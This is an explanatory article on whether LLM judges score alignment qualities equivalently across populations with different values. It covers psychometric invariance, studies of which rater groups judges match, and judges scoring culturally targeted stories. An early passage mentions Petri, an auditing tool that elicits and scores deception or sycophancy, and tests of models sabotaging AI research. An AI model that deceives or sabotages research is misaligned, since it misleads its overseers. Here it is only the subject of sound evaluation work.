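# Testing whether LLM judges measure alignment qualities equivalently across populations with different values

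## What equivalent measurement means for an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) that uses an evaluator's criteria to score other models' outputs or choose between them. An output is one response to one prompt. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental-hygiene chatbot, notes that judges are cheaper and faster than human graders. It also cites a 2023 result by Zheng and colleagues, in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks.

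Developers use judges to test for safety as well as product quality. Anthropic has used a toolbox called Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An "auditor" model simulates scenarios that might bring out deception or sycophancy, and a judge model scores the transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Below, "alignment qualities" means the properties that judges score in this kind of work, such as harmlessness, respect or honesty.

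### Rubric scoring and the usual check

Most judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria called items. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the judge received the full rubric in its instructions and returned a single digit from 0 to 3 for each of 480 responses. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge marked each rubric item as satisfied or not. The second format is more useful for testing equivalence because it gives several scores for the same output, so an analyst can examine each item separately.

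Researchers usually compare a judge with a few people before relying on it. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, three legal experts scored the responses of six models on 50 tasks. The judge agreed with them on 79.36% of item scores on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. (Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.) In the step-wise rubric study, two of the authors annotated 664 rubric items and agreed with the judge on 89.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.76. The causal-caution study had a smaller check, in which its author, an econometrician, scored 50 responses from one model in one experimental condition without seeing the judge's scores. The author acknowledges that this does not fully guarantee the judge's validity for the other models and conditions.

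That admission would fit many validation studies. A few experts review a few outputs, their agreement with the judge is decent, and the judge then scores everything else. The inference holds if the judge works the same way on everything else, but high consistency does not guarantee that. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as a measuring instrument and points out that an instrument can be reliable without being valid. The judges tested in the paper scored 0.945 for holding steady when only surface features changed, but 0.319 for responding when the property under test changed.

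### The question

Developers increasingly tune models to the preferences of particular groups. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) lists several methods, including specialised "community models" that work alongside a general one, and fine-tuning that lets a single model serve several cultures. Suppose one model is tuned to the preferences of population A and another to those of population B, which holds different values. Experts from A check an LLM judge and find that it agrees well with them. The judge then scores both models on respect, and each averages 4 out of 5. Are the two models equally respectful?

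*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that raises this question. The researchers fine-tuned models on feedback from liberal or conservative, White or Black, and female or male participants. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' outputs for toxicity and emotional awareness. Models tuned on liberal feedback scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservative feedback, and the gap between White and Black feedback was about as large. The judge had passed a check in which two human experts evaluated 50 responses, with 85% agreement across both qualities.

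The five-point difference may mean that the liberal-tuned models really did pay more attention to users' emotions, or that GPT-4o-mini recognises emotional awareness more readily when a model expresses it in a style that liberal raters prefer. An overall agreement rate on 50 responses cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it could be high even if the judge consistently scored one group's outputs too high or too low. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss cultural nuance.

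### Latent variables and Meredith's definition

Nobody can observe respect directly in the way one can count the words of an output. An evaluator sees item scores (does the output avoid insults, does it take the user's stated view seriously) and infers the quality behind them. Statisticians call the inferred quantity a latent variable. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the link between one item and the latent variable in its simplest form:

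Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the score on item i, and ξ is the unobserved quality. The loading λᵢ is how much the expected score rises when ξ rises by one unit. The intercept αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is noise.

The standard definition of equivalent measurement comes from psychometrics, the statistics of psychological and educational testing. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, took it over from Mellenbergh. With X for the scores and F for their probability distribution, it reads:

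F(X | quality, group) = F(X | quality)

Measurement is equivalent when outputs of equal quality have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. Meredith proved that this holds exactly when score and group are independent at every level of quality. For example, among equally respectful outputs, knowing the scores doesn't help identify which came from the A-tuned model.

The definition covers the whole distribution of scores, so equal averages are not enough. Meredith gives the example of selection for jobs or college places, where equally qualified people have different chances of getting in if scores scatter more widely in one group. The same problem would arise if a developer blocked every output that the judge scored below a cutoff. If the judge were accurate on average for both models but noisier on B's outputs, then among outputs whose quality is well above the cutoff,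 it would wrongly block more of B's.

Invariance also depends on how the population is divided into groups. Meredith notes that a test may be invariant between men and women but not among the smaller groups formed by splitting each sex by age. Similarly, a judge may treat liberal-tuned and conservative-tuned models alike but treat models tuned for older and younger conservatives differently.

Sühr and colleagues think that nobody can take invariance for granted even between language models, because developers fine-tune them so differently. They discuss giving human tests and benchmarks to models, where the model answers the questions. An LLM judge adds a second model, which serves as the measuring instrument. Invariance is still required, because it concerns the relation between scores and the thing scored, however the scores are produced. Wu, Li and Zumbo write mainly about comparisons between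 countries, but they hold that their advice applies to groups of any kind and that nobody should assume comparability without evidence.

### Impact and bias

A gap in scores between two groups may reflect a real difference in the latent variable, which psychometricians call impact, or a fault in the measurement, which they call bias. Wells, in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*, explains invariance with a gauge that estimates the perimeter of objects. If the gauge gives an average of 42 cm for a pile of rectangles and 40 cm for a pile of circles, the rectangles may have longer perimeters, which is impact, or the gauge may add 2 cm whenever it measures a shape with corners, which is bias. Measuring a rectangle and a circle with the same true perimeter would show whether the gauge is biased. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call this "the need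 to compare the comparable".

For a judge, the equation above shows how the two combine. If an item has the same loading in both groups, then

gap in mean scores = gap in intercepts + loading × gap in mean quality

where the first term is bias and the second is impact. The terms can cancel. Suppose the loading is 1, B's model is really 0.4 points more respectful, and the judge takes 0.4 points off for B's unfamiliar forms of politeness. Both models then average 4 out of 5. So equal scores do not imply equal quality, any more than unequal scores imply unequal quality, unless the bias term is zero or somebody knows its size. Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, gives the general rule: a difference in raw scores supports a conclusion about the underlying attribute only if the same attribute relates to the same observations in the same way in each group.

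A tape measure can check the gauge by settling which rectangle matches which circle, but an LLM judge can't be checked this way because, as Wells points out, latent variables have no gold standard. For qualities like respect or harmlessness, the nearest substitute is a set of reference ratings, meaning human scores of the same outputs, but the raters also belong to particular populations.

### Three levels of invariance

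Meredith's full condition is hard to establish, so researchers usually work upwards through weaker ones, most often with multi-group factor analysis.

- Configural invariance: the same rubric items belong to the same latent variables in every group.
- Metric invariance: in addition, each item responds equally strongly to the quality in every group, so that loadings are equal.
- Scalar invariance: in addition, each item has the same baseline score in every group, so that intercepts are equal.

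If the item "addresses the user formally" goes together with the other respect items in A-tuned outputs but with items about coldness in B-tuned outputs, configural invariance fails. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a health questionnaire, concludes that scale scores are not comparable across groups at all when this happens. If the item belongs to respect in both sets of outputs but is only weakly related to it in B's, metric invariance fails. If it is equally related to respect in both, but B's outputs score half a point lower on the item at the same level of respect, scalar invariance fails. Researchers can then test items individually to look for the ones responsible.

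How much a failure of equivalence matters depends on what the scores are for. Borsboom observes that a test with biased group averages may still order people correctly within each group. Similarly, a judge that scores all of B's outputs half a point too low could still pick the best of five B-tuned models. Rankings within a group become unreliable, however, if the bias comes from a second attribute that also varies within the group. A judge that rewards formality would misjudge B's outputs against A's, and B's more casual models against its more formal ones.

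### Which groups?

The word "group" in Meredith's definition can stand for three different things in research on LLM judges, and each leads to a different study.

| Groups compared | What stays the same | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of models tuned for A and for B | The judge | Does a given score stand for the same quality in both sets of outputs? |
| Human raters from A and from B | The outputs | Do the two populations apply the same standard? |
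| Human raters and the judge | The outputs | Does the judge score as people do? |

Meredith's definition applies directly when outputs are compared by the population their model was tuned for, because the group is then a property of the thing measured. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) makes a simple comparison of this kind, using model families instead of populations. Three people and an LLM judge scored the same sample of work that participants had produced with language models. The judge's mean score was 0.33 points above the human mean for work made with GPT models and 0.15 points above it for work made with Claude models. The 0.18-point difference between these gaps was not significant (p = 0.07), but this is weak evidence that the judge scores both families equivalently, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference of this size. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic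 Monoculture* (2025) also reports separate results by group, for a judge that decides which of two responses better fits a given value. Its accuracy ranged from 80% to 91% across five languages and two value dimensions, a spread that a single pooled figure would have hidden.

Ali and colleagues also found that ratings differed by the rater's own population. Their 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany rated responses from a common pool. After adjusting for other characteristics, the odds of a higher emotional-awareness rating were 27% greater for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% greater for Black than for White participants. The groups that gave higher ratings were therefore the ones whose feedback produced the lower-scoring models. If the experts who checked GPT-4o-mini had come from a different population, they might have endorsed a different judge.

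Such differences can have more than one source. *Different Kinds of DIF* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) distinguishes absolute measurement, which uses one scale for everybody, from relative measurement, in which respondents compare themselves with their own group. A person asked "are you tall?" probably compares themselves with their compatriots. Raters may likewise call a reply respectful if it is politer than what they usually hear. A 4 from a rater in A and a 4 from a rater in B would then represent different amounts of respect, even if both raters define respect the same way.

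Most validation work instead compares the judge with humans. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), for example, fits separate statistical models to human and LLM ratings of text summaries, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports significant differences between human and LLM raters. Neither kind of result shows whether a judge scores A's and B's models equivalently. A judge could score every output half a point lower than people do and still compare the two models fairly. Close agreement with A's experts doesn't establish fairness either, because the judge might overlook the same things about B that they do.

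The case of the two models that both average 4 therefore involves two groupings, by tuned model and by rater. If A's experts rate outputs from both models and the judge agrees with them equally well on each, that is evidence that the judge applies A's standard consistently. Ratings from people in B are still needed to find out whether they would recognise the quality it scores as respect.

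## Whose judgements LLM judges reproduce

If people in A and people in B rate the same outputs differently, no judge can agree fully with both. Several research teams have studied whose ratings LLM judges come closest to. They take texts that many people have already rated, sort the raters by race, gender, age or education, and compare the judge's ratings with each group's ratings of the same texts.

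### Measuring the distance between a judge and a group

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) is the most detailed of these studies. It used 7,210 English texts with 43,402 ratings from 971 people, about six ratings per text. The texts were tweets rated for intimacy, Reddit comments rated for offensiveness and workplace emails rated for politeness, all on five-point scales. The judges were 23 open-weight models (anyone can download them) with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, which are trained only to predict text, and twelve were instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Judges used in practice are normally instruction-tuned.

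Many comparisons reduce each group to its average rating, which can hide disagreement. In one example from the study, four men and four women rated the same Reddit comment for offensiveness. Two men chose the second-lowest option and two chose the middle one. Two women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. The averages are identical, so any rating a judge gave would look equally close to both groups.

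Occhipinti and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions. For each text they read off the probability that the model gave to each of the five options, and measured how far this was from the spread of a group's ratings using the earth mover's distance:

EMD(p, q) = Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

Here p is the judge's distribution, q is the group's, and K is the number of options. Pₖ is the total probability the judge gives to the lowest k options, and Qₖ is the share of the group's ratings that fall there. The distance is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. For the men and women above, the four terms are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so the distance is 1. The researchers convert this into a similarity score, s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1), which is 1 when the distributions match perfectly and 0 when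 they are concentrated entirely at opposite ends of the scale. The similarity between the men and women is 0.75.

### Which raters judges match by default

When the prompt mentioned no group, the judges' ratings were on average closest to those of White and college-educated raters. The gap in similarity between White and Black raters averaged 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 corresponds to moving a little under a fifth of the probability by one point. Gender gaps were below 0.01.

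The results behind these averages vary somewhat between tasks. All 12 tuned models were closer to White than to Black raters on politeness and intimacy, but only nine were on offensiveness, where the average gap was 0.023. The education result varies even more between tasks. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 tuned models were closest to raters with a high-school education or less.

The sizes of the gaps also depend on how many people rated each text. A single rating puts a group's whole distribution on one option, while six ratings usually spread over several, and a judge's prediction will on average be closer to the more spread-out distribution. Many texts had only one Black or one Asian rater. To remove this effect, Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison using one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. The base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few changed sign,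 so most of the 0.089 reflects the number of raters. The tuned models' gaps also shrank, but the race gaps stayed positive in every tuned model. The ordering of the groups is therefore better established than the sizes of the gaps between them.

Other researchers have found a similar default in commercial models. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on offensiveness and politeness. It measured error as the absolute difference between a model's rating and a group's average rating. On politeness, all nine models had larger errors for Black and Asian raters than for White raters. GPT-4's error was 0.11 points larger for Black raters and 0.17 points larger for Asian raters on the five-point scale. The offensiveness results were more mixed. Six models had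 significantly larger errors for Black than for White raters, two showed no significant difference, and one, Tulu2-7B, was slightly closer to Black raters.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared the models' ratings with individual ratings instead of group averages. GPT-4o and Claude were about 0.2 points further from Black than from White raters on offensiveness, and about 0.15 points further on politeness. The models were also further from raters who had not finished high school, by 0.34 to 0.57 points on politeness, but the sample contained only 76 politeness ratings from them.

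Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, looked beyond text rating and asked 26 models for numerical judgements of what is legally reasonable, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take. They also surveyed 500 people. About half answered the same question as the models, and the others gave an ideal amount. The models' answers tended to be closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents, though Patel and colleagues call for more systematic research to confirm this. The findings on age are mixed. Schäfer and colleagues found that models' offensiveness ratings were further from those of older raters, while most of the tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were closest to the youngest group.

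### Asking a judge to answer as a member of a group

A developer who has no raters from population B might tell the judge to answer as a person from B would. Researchers call this sociodemographic prompting. Occhipinti and colleagues tested it by adding a line to the prompt that described the rater's race, age, gender or education, or two of these at once. They checked whether the judge's distribution moved towards the named group's ratings.

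Naming a rater's demographic group made 10 of the 11 base models more similar to that group on average. Of the 12 tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. The average effect on tuned models was close to zero, but the effects on individual groups were larger. Naming a White or male rater brought tuned judges slightly closer to those groups. Naming a Black rater reduced similarity to Black raters by 0.033 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.048). On offensiveness, the reduction was 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 when the profile was a Black woman. Similarity to Asian raters and to women each fell by 0.035 on that task. On politeness, similarity did not fall for any minority profile.

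The paper's summary is that conditioning helps majority groups and hurts minority groups. That fits the results for race and gender better than those for education, where tuned judges moved closer to people with a high-school education and further from people with graduate degrees. Among the tuned models, larger models had higher overall similarity (r = 0.85), but across all 23 models, size had essentially no correlation with the benefit from naming a group (r = 0.016).

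Sun and colleagues also found that naming a group in the prompt had mixed effects. With GPT-4, naming an Asian rater reduced the error on politeness by 0.11 points, while naming a Black rater increased it by 0.13. Refusals make some of their other results harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 gave invalid responses to 1.3% of the offensiveness prompts that named no group and 71.1% of those that named a Black person. Its apparent improvement for Black raters on that task is therefore based on less than a third of the texts. Refusals cannot explain the results of Occhipinti and colleagues, because their tuned models put at least 99.7% of their probability on the five permitted answers.

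### The stereotype explanation

Occhipinti and colleagues think that a profile pushes tuned judges towards a stereotype of the group. If a judge represented a group faithfully, naming the group should change its ratings by about as much as the group really differs from the average rater. The researchers compared the two quantities on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task and group named | Group's real difference from the average rater | Change in tuned judges' ratings |
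|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Offensiveness, woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black raters did find the comments more offensive than average, but the judges exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet naming a woman raised the judges' offensiveness ratings. These results are what one would expect if the models had picked up an assumption that women and minorities take offence more easily. On politeness, the judges' ratings moved in the opposite direction to those of Asian raters.

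A stereotype probably explains only part of the effect on similarity, which also depends on how the judge rates without a profile. For Black raters on offensiveness, similarity fell by 0.074 while ratings rose by 0.080 on the same scale. Almost all of the rise therefore took the judges' ratings further from those of Black raters, which suggests that tuned judges were already rating most comments at least as severely as Black raters did. If so, even an increase of the correct size, 0.052, would have reduced similarity. On politeness, by contrast, judges without a profile rated the emails at 0.38 on average, against a human average of 0.58. Profiles tended to raise these ratings, which improved similarity even though only 5 of the 11 profiles moved them in the direction in which the group really differed.

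Part of the change may also come from adding any personal details at all. Schäfer and colleagues tried placebo profiles, which gave the rater's height, zodiac sign, house number and favourite colour. These changed ratings substantially, sometimes more than demographic profiles did, but no particular detail had a distinctive effect. A placebo effect could therefore account for some of the change, though it could not easily explain why naming a White rater lowers offensiveness ratings and naming a Black rater raises them.

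Whichever explanation is right, telling a judge to answer as somebody from B is a poor way to find out what people in B think. Occhipinti and colleagues say it should not replace recruiting raters from the groups of interest.

### Evidence against a general demographic bias

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets, with three differently worded prompts for each, and recorded whether the model chose exactly the same label as each human rater. They then used logistic regression to see what predicted a match.

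Raters' demographics had small effects on how often the models agreed with them, and the direction depended on the dataset. The models agreed more often with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more often with non-white raters on a set of social media posts rated for toxicity. Within a dataset, the three models generally leaned the same way. The regressions put the probability of agreement for every demographic group between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The strongest predictor by far was how much the human raters disagreed about a text. Brown and colleagues concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers use LLMs to label data.

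*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) combined about 220,000 ratings from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. It compared the ratings of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar-10.7B with the average ratings of each demographic group. Most differences in how closely the models matched each group disappeared or reversed from one dataset to another. The models matched women slightly better than men in four datasets, and men better than women in the fifth. Only the difference between White and Black raters had the same direction in every dataset. GPT-4o mini's correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.80 with White raters and from 0.41 to 0.72 with Black raters.

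Alipour and colleagues then asked whether something other than demographics could produce these differences. They proposed three confounders:

- Difficulty is how widely the ratings of a text vary. If one group happens to receive more of the hard texts, a judge will seem to agree with it less.
- Sensitivity is how offensive a person finds a text compared with the other people who rated it. Models trained to avoid offence may match sensitive raters better, and a few busy raters can dominate a small group.
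- Within-group agreement is how close a person's rating is to the average of their own demographic group. A judge cannot match a group closely if its members disagree among themselves.

A 2024 version of the paper, with two of the three models, gives the full regression. Gender, ethnicity and the dataset together produced a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where higher values mean the regression fits better. Adding the confounders and the rating itself raised it to 0.213. A model's odds of matching a Black rater were about 7% lower than its odds of matching a White rater before this adjustment, and about 11% lower after it. Alipour and colleagues also report that the bias is measurable when they account for the confounders.

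### How far the findings conflict

The five studies of text ratings overlap more than their conclusions suggest, because all of them use POPQUORN, a collection of ratings from a sample of US residents. It supplied two of the three tasks for Occhipinti and colleagues, both tasks for Sun and colleagues and for Schäfer and colleagues, two of the four datasets for Brown and colleagues, and one of the five for Alipour and colleagues. On POPQUORN, all five studies, including Brown and colleagues, find that models' ratings are closer to those of White raters. This is weaker evidence than five independent replications would be. By Brown and colleagues' count, the offensiveness ratings came from 262 people, of whom 65 were not White.

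The methods differ in what they compare with the judge, and this affects how large a gap they find.

| Study | Human ratings compared with the judge | Result for race |
|---|---|---|
| Occhipinti and colleagues | Each group's distribution | Closer to White raters in every tuned model, after matching the number of ratings |
| Sun and colleagues | Each group's average | Closer to White than Black raters in nine models of nine on politeness and six of nine on offensiveness |
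| Schäfer and colleagues | Individual ratings | 0.14 to 0.22 points closer to White than Black raters |
| Brown and colleagues | Individual ratings, white or non-white | Closer to white raters on two datasets and to non-white raters on one |
| Alipour and colleagues | Each group's average | Closer to White than Black raters on all five datasets |

Group averages exaggerate gaps in how well a judge predicts each group's ratings when one group has fewer raters. An average of one or two ratings is noisy, which makes it harder to predict even for a judge that favours neither group. In Sun and colleagues' data, the average offensiveness ratings from Black raters had a standard deviation of 1.27 across texts, against 0.79 for White raters.

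A simple calculation shows how much this could affect correlations. Suppose, for illustration, that in both groups 40% of the variation in a single rating reflects a view the group shares and the rest is noise, and that the judge correlates 0.75 with each group's shared view. With six White ratings per text and one Black rating, roughly the balance in POPQUORN's offensiveness data, the judge would correlate 0.67 with the White average and 0.47 with the Black one. Alipour and colleagues found 0.67 and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini on that dataset. A large gap in correlations can therefore arise with little or no difference in how the judge treats the two groups.

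Noise cannot explain everything, though. In one of the five datasets, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.61 with Hispanic raters and 0.45 with Black raters, although both groups were small (6.5% and 4.1% of raters). The gap between White and Black raters also appears in comparisons that use individual ratings, including Schäfer and colleagues' distances and Alipour and colleagues' regression. This gap is probably real, but smaller than the comparisons with averages suggest. The evidence is much weaker for a consistent preference between men and women, or between White raters and minorities in general.

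The clearest direct conflict is over the toxicity dataset NLPositionality. Brown and colleagues found more agreement with non-White raters, while Alipour and colleagues found more with White raters. The two teams used different parts of the dataset. Brown and colleagues had 1,082 raters, about 28% of them White, and Alipour and colleagues had 412, about 62% White. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-White raters into one group, which would largely conceal a difference like the one Alipour and colleagues found between Asian and Black raters. In their results, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.65 with Asian raters, almost the same as the 0.66 with White raters, but only 0.41 with Black raters.

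### What it means for confounders to explain more

Brown and colleagues and Alipour and colleagues show that demographics only weakly predict whether a judge will match a particular person's rating. Schäfer and colleagues agree that demographics explain little of the variation. But a judge can be consistently biased against a group even when group membership explains very little. If a judge's ratings are on average 0.2 points further from one group's ratings than from everyone else's, the group supplies 13% of the ratings, and the distances have a standard deviation of 1, group membership explains less than half a percent of the variation. Averaging over thousands of outputs cancels out most of the individual variation but not the systematic error.

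Some of the confounders may also be part of the difference between groups. Black raters in the POPQUORN sample rated the comments' offensiveness 2.10 on average, compared with 1.87 for White raters. Alipour and colleagues' measure of sensitivity would record some of that gap as a trait of individuals. Holding sensitivity constant helps explain why a judge disagrees with a group, but it doesn't show that the judge follows the group's standard.

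Difficulty raises a similar problem because both teams measure it by disagreement among raters. If everybody in A rates an output 4 for respect and everybody in B rates it 2, the output counts as difficult, although neither population found it hard to rate. A judge that rates it 4 agrees with everybody in A and nobody in B. Brown and colleagues checked whether their measure of disagreement masked demographic effects by leaving it out of the regression, and the results hardly changed. This makes the problem less worrying for their four datasets, but it could matter more for populations chosen because their values differ.

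### From demographic groups to values

Race, gender and education only roughly indicate a person's values. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict how individual people would rate texts. Adding a person's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, whereas adding examples of that person's own ratings improved them by a relatively large margin. People in the same demographic group can evidently hold quite different standards. An LLM judge might therefore treat Black and White raters alike on average and still favour, say, religious conservatives over secular liberals within each group. Studies that group people by culture or declared values, covered in the next section, come closer to populations A and B.

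A further limitation is that people wrote nearly all of the texts, which include Reddit comments, tweets and emails. Responses from tuned chatbots contain fewer slurs and insults, and two tuned chatbots may differ mainly in how they give advice, express disagreement or handle a user's beliefs. A judge's record on abusive comments may be a poor guide to how it scores these behaviours. The subject of a text can also affect the judgement. *Rating the Raters* reports that judges' thresholds for calling a comment hateful change with the group it targets.

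None of these studies compares outputs from models tuned to different populations, so none can show whether a judge scores A's and B's models equivalently.

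## How judges score outputs made for different cultures and value groups

Comparing A's model with B's differs from comparing groups of raters on the same texts, because the models produce different outputs and a judge may be better at scoring one set than the other. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to testing this comparison between models.

### Stories for five African communities

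In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes. Seven language models wrote the stories, whose characters came from five communities: Kikuyu and Luo (Kenya), Hausa (Nigeria), AmaXhosa (South Africa) and Xichangana (Mozambique). The 19 raters identified with these communities, had lived in the region and regularly used the language. After practising on 20 stories, each person rated about 40 stories for their own community on a scale from 0 (no recognisable cultural markers) to 100 (strong, coherent and authentic alignment with the community).

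Five judges (Kimi-K2.6, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-5.5 and two sizes of Qwen-3.5) scored the same stories on the same scale. The prompt named the culture but gave no examples of how its members rate stories. The table gives the range across the judges. Agreement among raters is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if they always give identical scores and around 0 if their scores are unrelated.

| Community | Raters | Agreement among raters | Correlation of judges with raters' average | Judges' average minus raters' average |
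|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

The last two columns measure different things, so a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. GPT-5.5 gave the AmaXhosa stories the same average score as the community's raters did, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with theirs, so they mostly didn't reflect which stories the raters thought were better. None of the five AmaXhosa correlations was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

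Disagreement among raters limits how high these correlations can go, since no judge can predict noise. If single raters agree at level ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and a judge that knew the raters' shared view perfectly would correlate with their average at the square root of this. That ceiling is about 0.95 for Luo, 0.87 for AmaXhosa and 0.81 for Xichangana. Noise therefore explains little of the AmaXhosa result. AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another about as well as Luo raters, yet the judges tracked one group closely and the other hardly at all.

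Small samples are a bigger worry. With 40 stories, the 95% confidence interval around Kimi's AmaXhosa correlation of 0.33 runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.58. The correlation is clearly lower than Kimi's 0.89 for Luo, but the difference from its 0.54 for Kikuyu could be due to chance. Both AmaXhosa raters were women in their late twenties, so their shared views may not match those of the wider community.

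The Xichangana correlations may understate how well the judges respond to differences in quality. The raters disliked nearly all of the stories, giving them an average score of 24.5 with a standard deviation of only 4.5, and correlations shrink when scores vary so little.

However, a narrow range cannot explain why the judges scored the same stories between 60 and 69. On the rubric, the judges' scores mean that most cultural markers are meaningfully incorporated, while the raters' lower scores mean that the use of markers is weak or generic. In group discussions, the Xichangana raters gave specific reasons for their low scores. The Portuguese was fluent but full of gerunds typical of Brazil, and one rater objected to a patient who wore a hat to a hospital consultation, which people in their community consider disrespectful. In some stories, the raters could find no cultural markers at all.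 A judge could easily miss the first two faults if it treated fluent Portuguese and a plausible clinic as signs of a good fit.

Language may explain some of the differences between communities, because the Xichangana stories were the only ones in Portuguese, but it cannot explain all of them. The Kikuyu and Luo stories were both in English and both communities live in Kenya, yet GPT-5.5's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with Kikuyu raters' scores and 0.88 with Luo raters' scores. The model also scored the Kikuyu stories 15 points lower than Kikuyu raters did, and the Luo stories 4 points lower than Luo raters did.

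Alternatively, the Xichangana raters may have been harsher. No rater scored stories from more than one community, so the study cannot distinguish a lenient judge from harsh raters. If every rater used the scale the same way, GPT-5.5's errors alone would put Xichangana stories 51 points ahead of Kikuyu stories with the same community ratings.

### Why agreement among judges is not enough

All five judges overrated the Xichangana stories by similar amounts. An evaluator who used a panel of judges because they had no Xichangana raters would have seen the judges agree and might have trusted the result. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of mistake on a much larger scale, with 170,890 calls to 42 judges. Fifteen were ordinary models, and the rest were variants the researchers trained or prompted to judge better.

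The researchers' clearest evidence comes from 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages about health, finance and everyday life. Three people rated each answer, and five LLM judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored it on three criteria. Task quality covered requirements a rater can verify, while the researchers classed linguistic acceptability and hallucinations as subjective. They then compared the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people.

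| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On the two subjective criteria, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58% to 66% as much as two people. On task quality, a judge and a person agreed 88% as much as two people. Every column compares single raters, which matters because an average is easier to match. Comparing judges with the average of all three people would have raised their task-quality correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, which would have made it seem that judges agreed with people more than two people agreed with each other (0.474).

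Two judges can agree because both recognise quality or because both make the same mistakes. Standard corrections for noise give a rough idea of the balance. The calculation squares the correlation between judges and people, then divides it by the product of the judges' correlation with each other and the people's correlation with each other. The result estimates how much of the variation in the judges' common view the people's common view accounts for, which is 34% for linguistic acceptability, 45% for hallucinations and 70% for task quality. On linguistic acceptability, about two-thirds of what the judges had in common was therefore something the people did not share. These estimates assume that the judges are interchangeable, that the people are too, and that their remaining errors are independent.

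Adding judges to a panel averages out their individual errors but not the errors they share. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by comparing panels of one to five judges with the average of two human raters. They report the results as angles, which are converted to correlations here. On linguistic acceptability, one judge reached a correlation of about 0.25 and five reached 0.38, compared with 0.43 for the third human rater. They extrapolate that even an unlimited number of such judges would reach only about 0.40.

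That figure is close to the human one, but it is for a whole panel of judges, while the human figure is for one person. By the reliability formula above, an unlimited panel of people would reach about 0.73, so the gap between judges and people is much wider when both are averaged.

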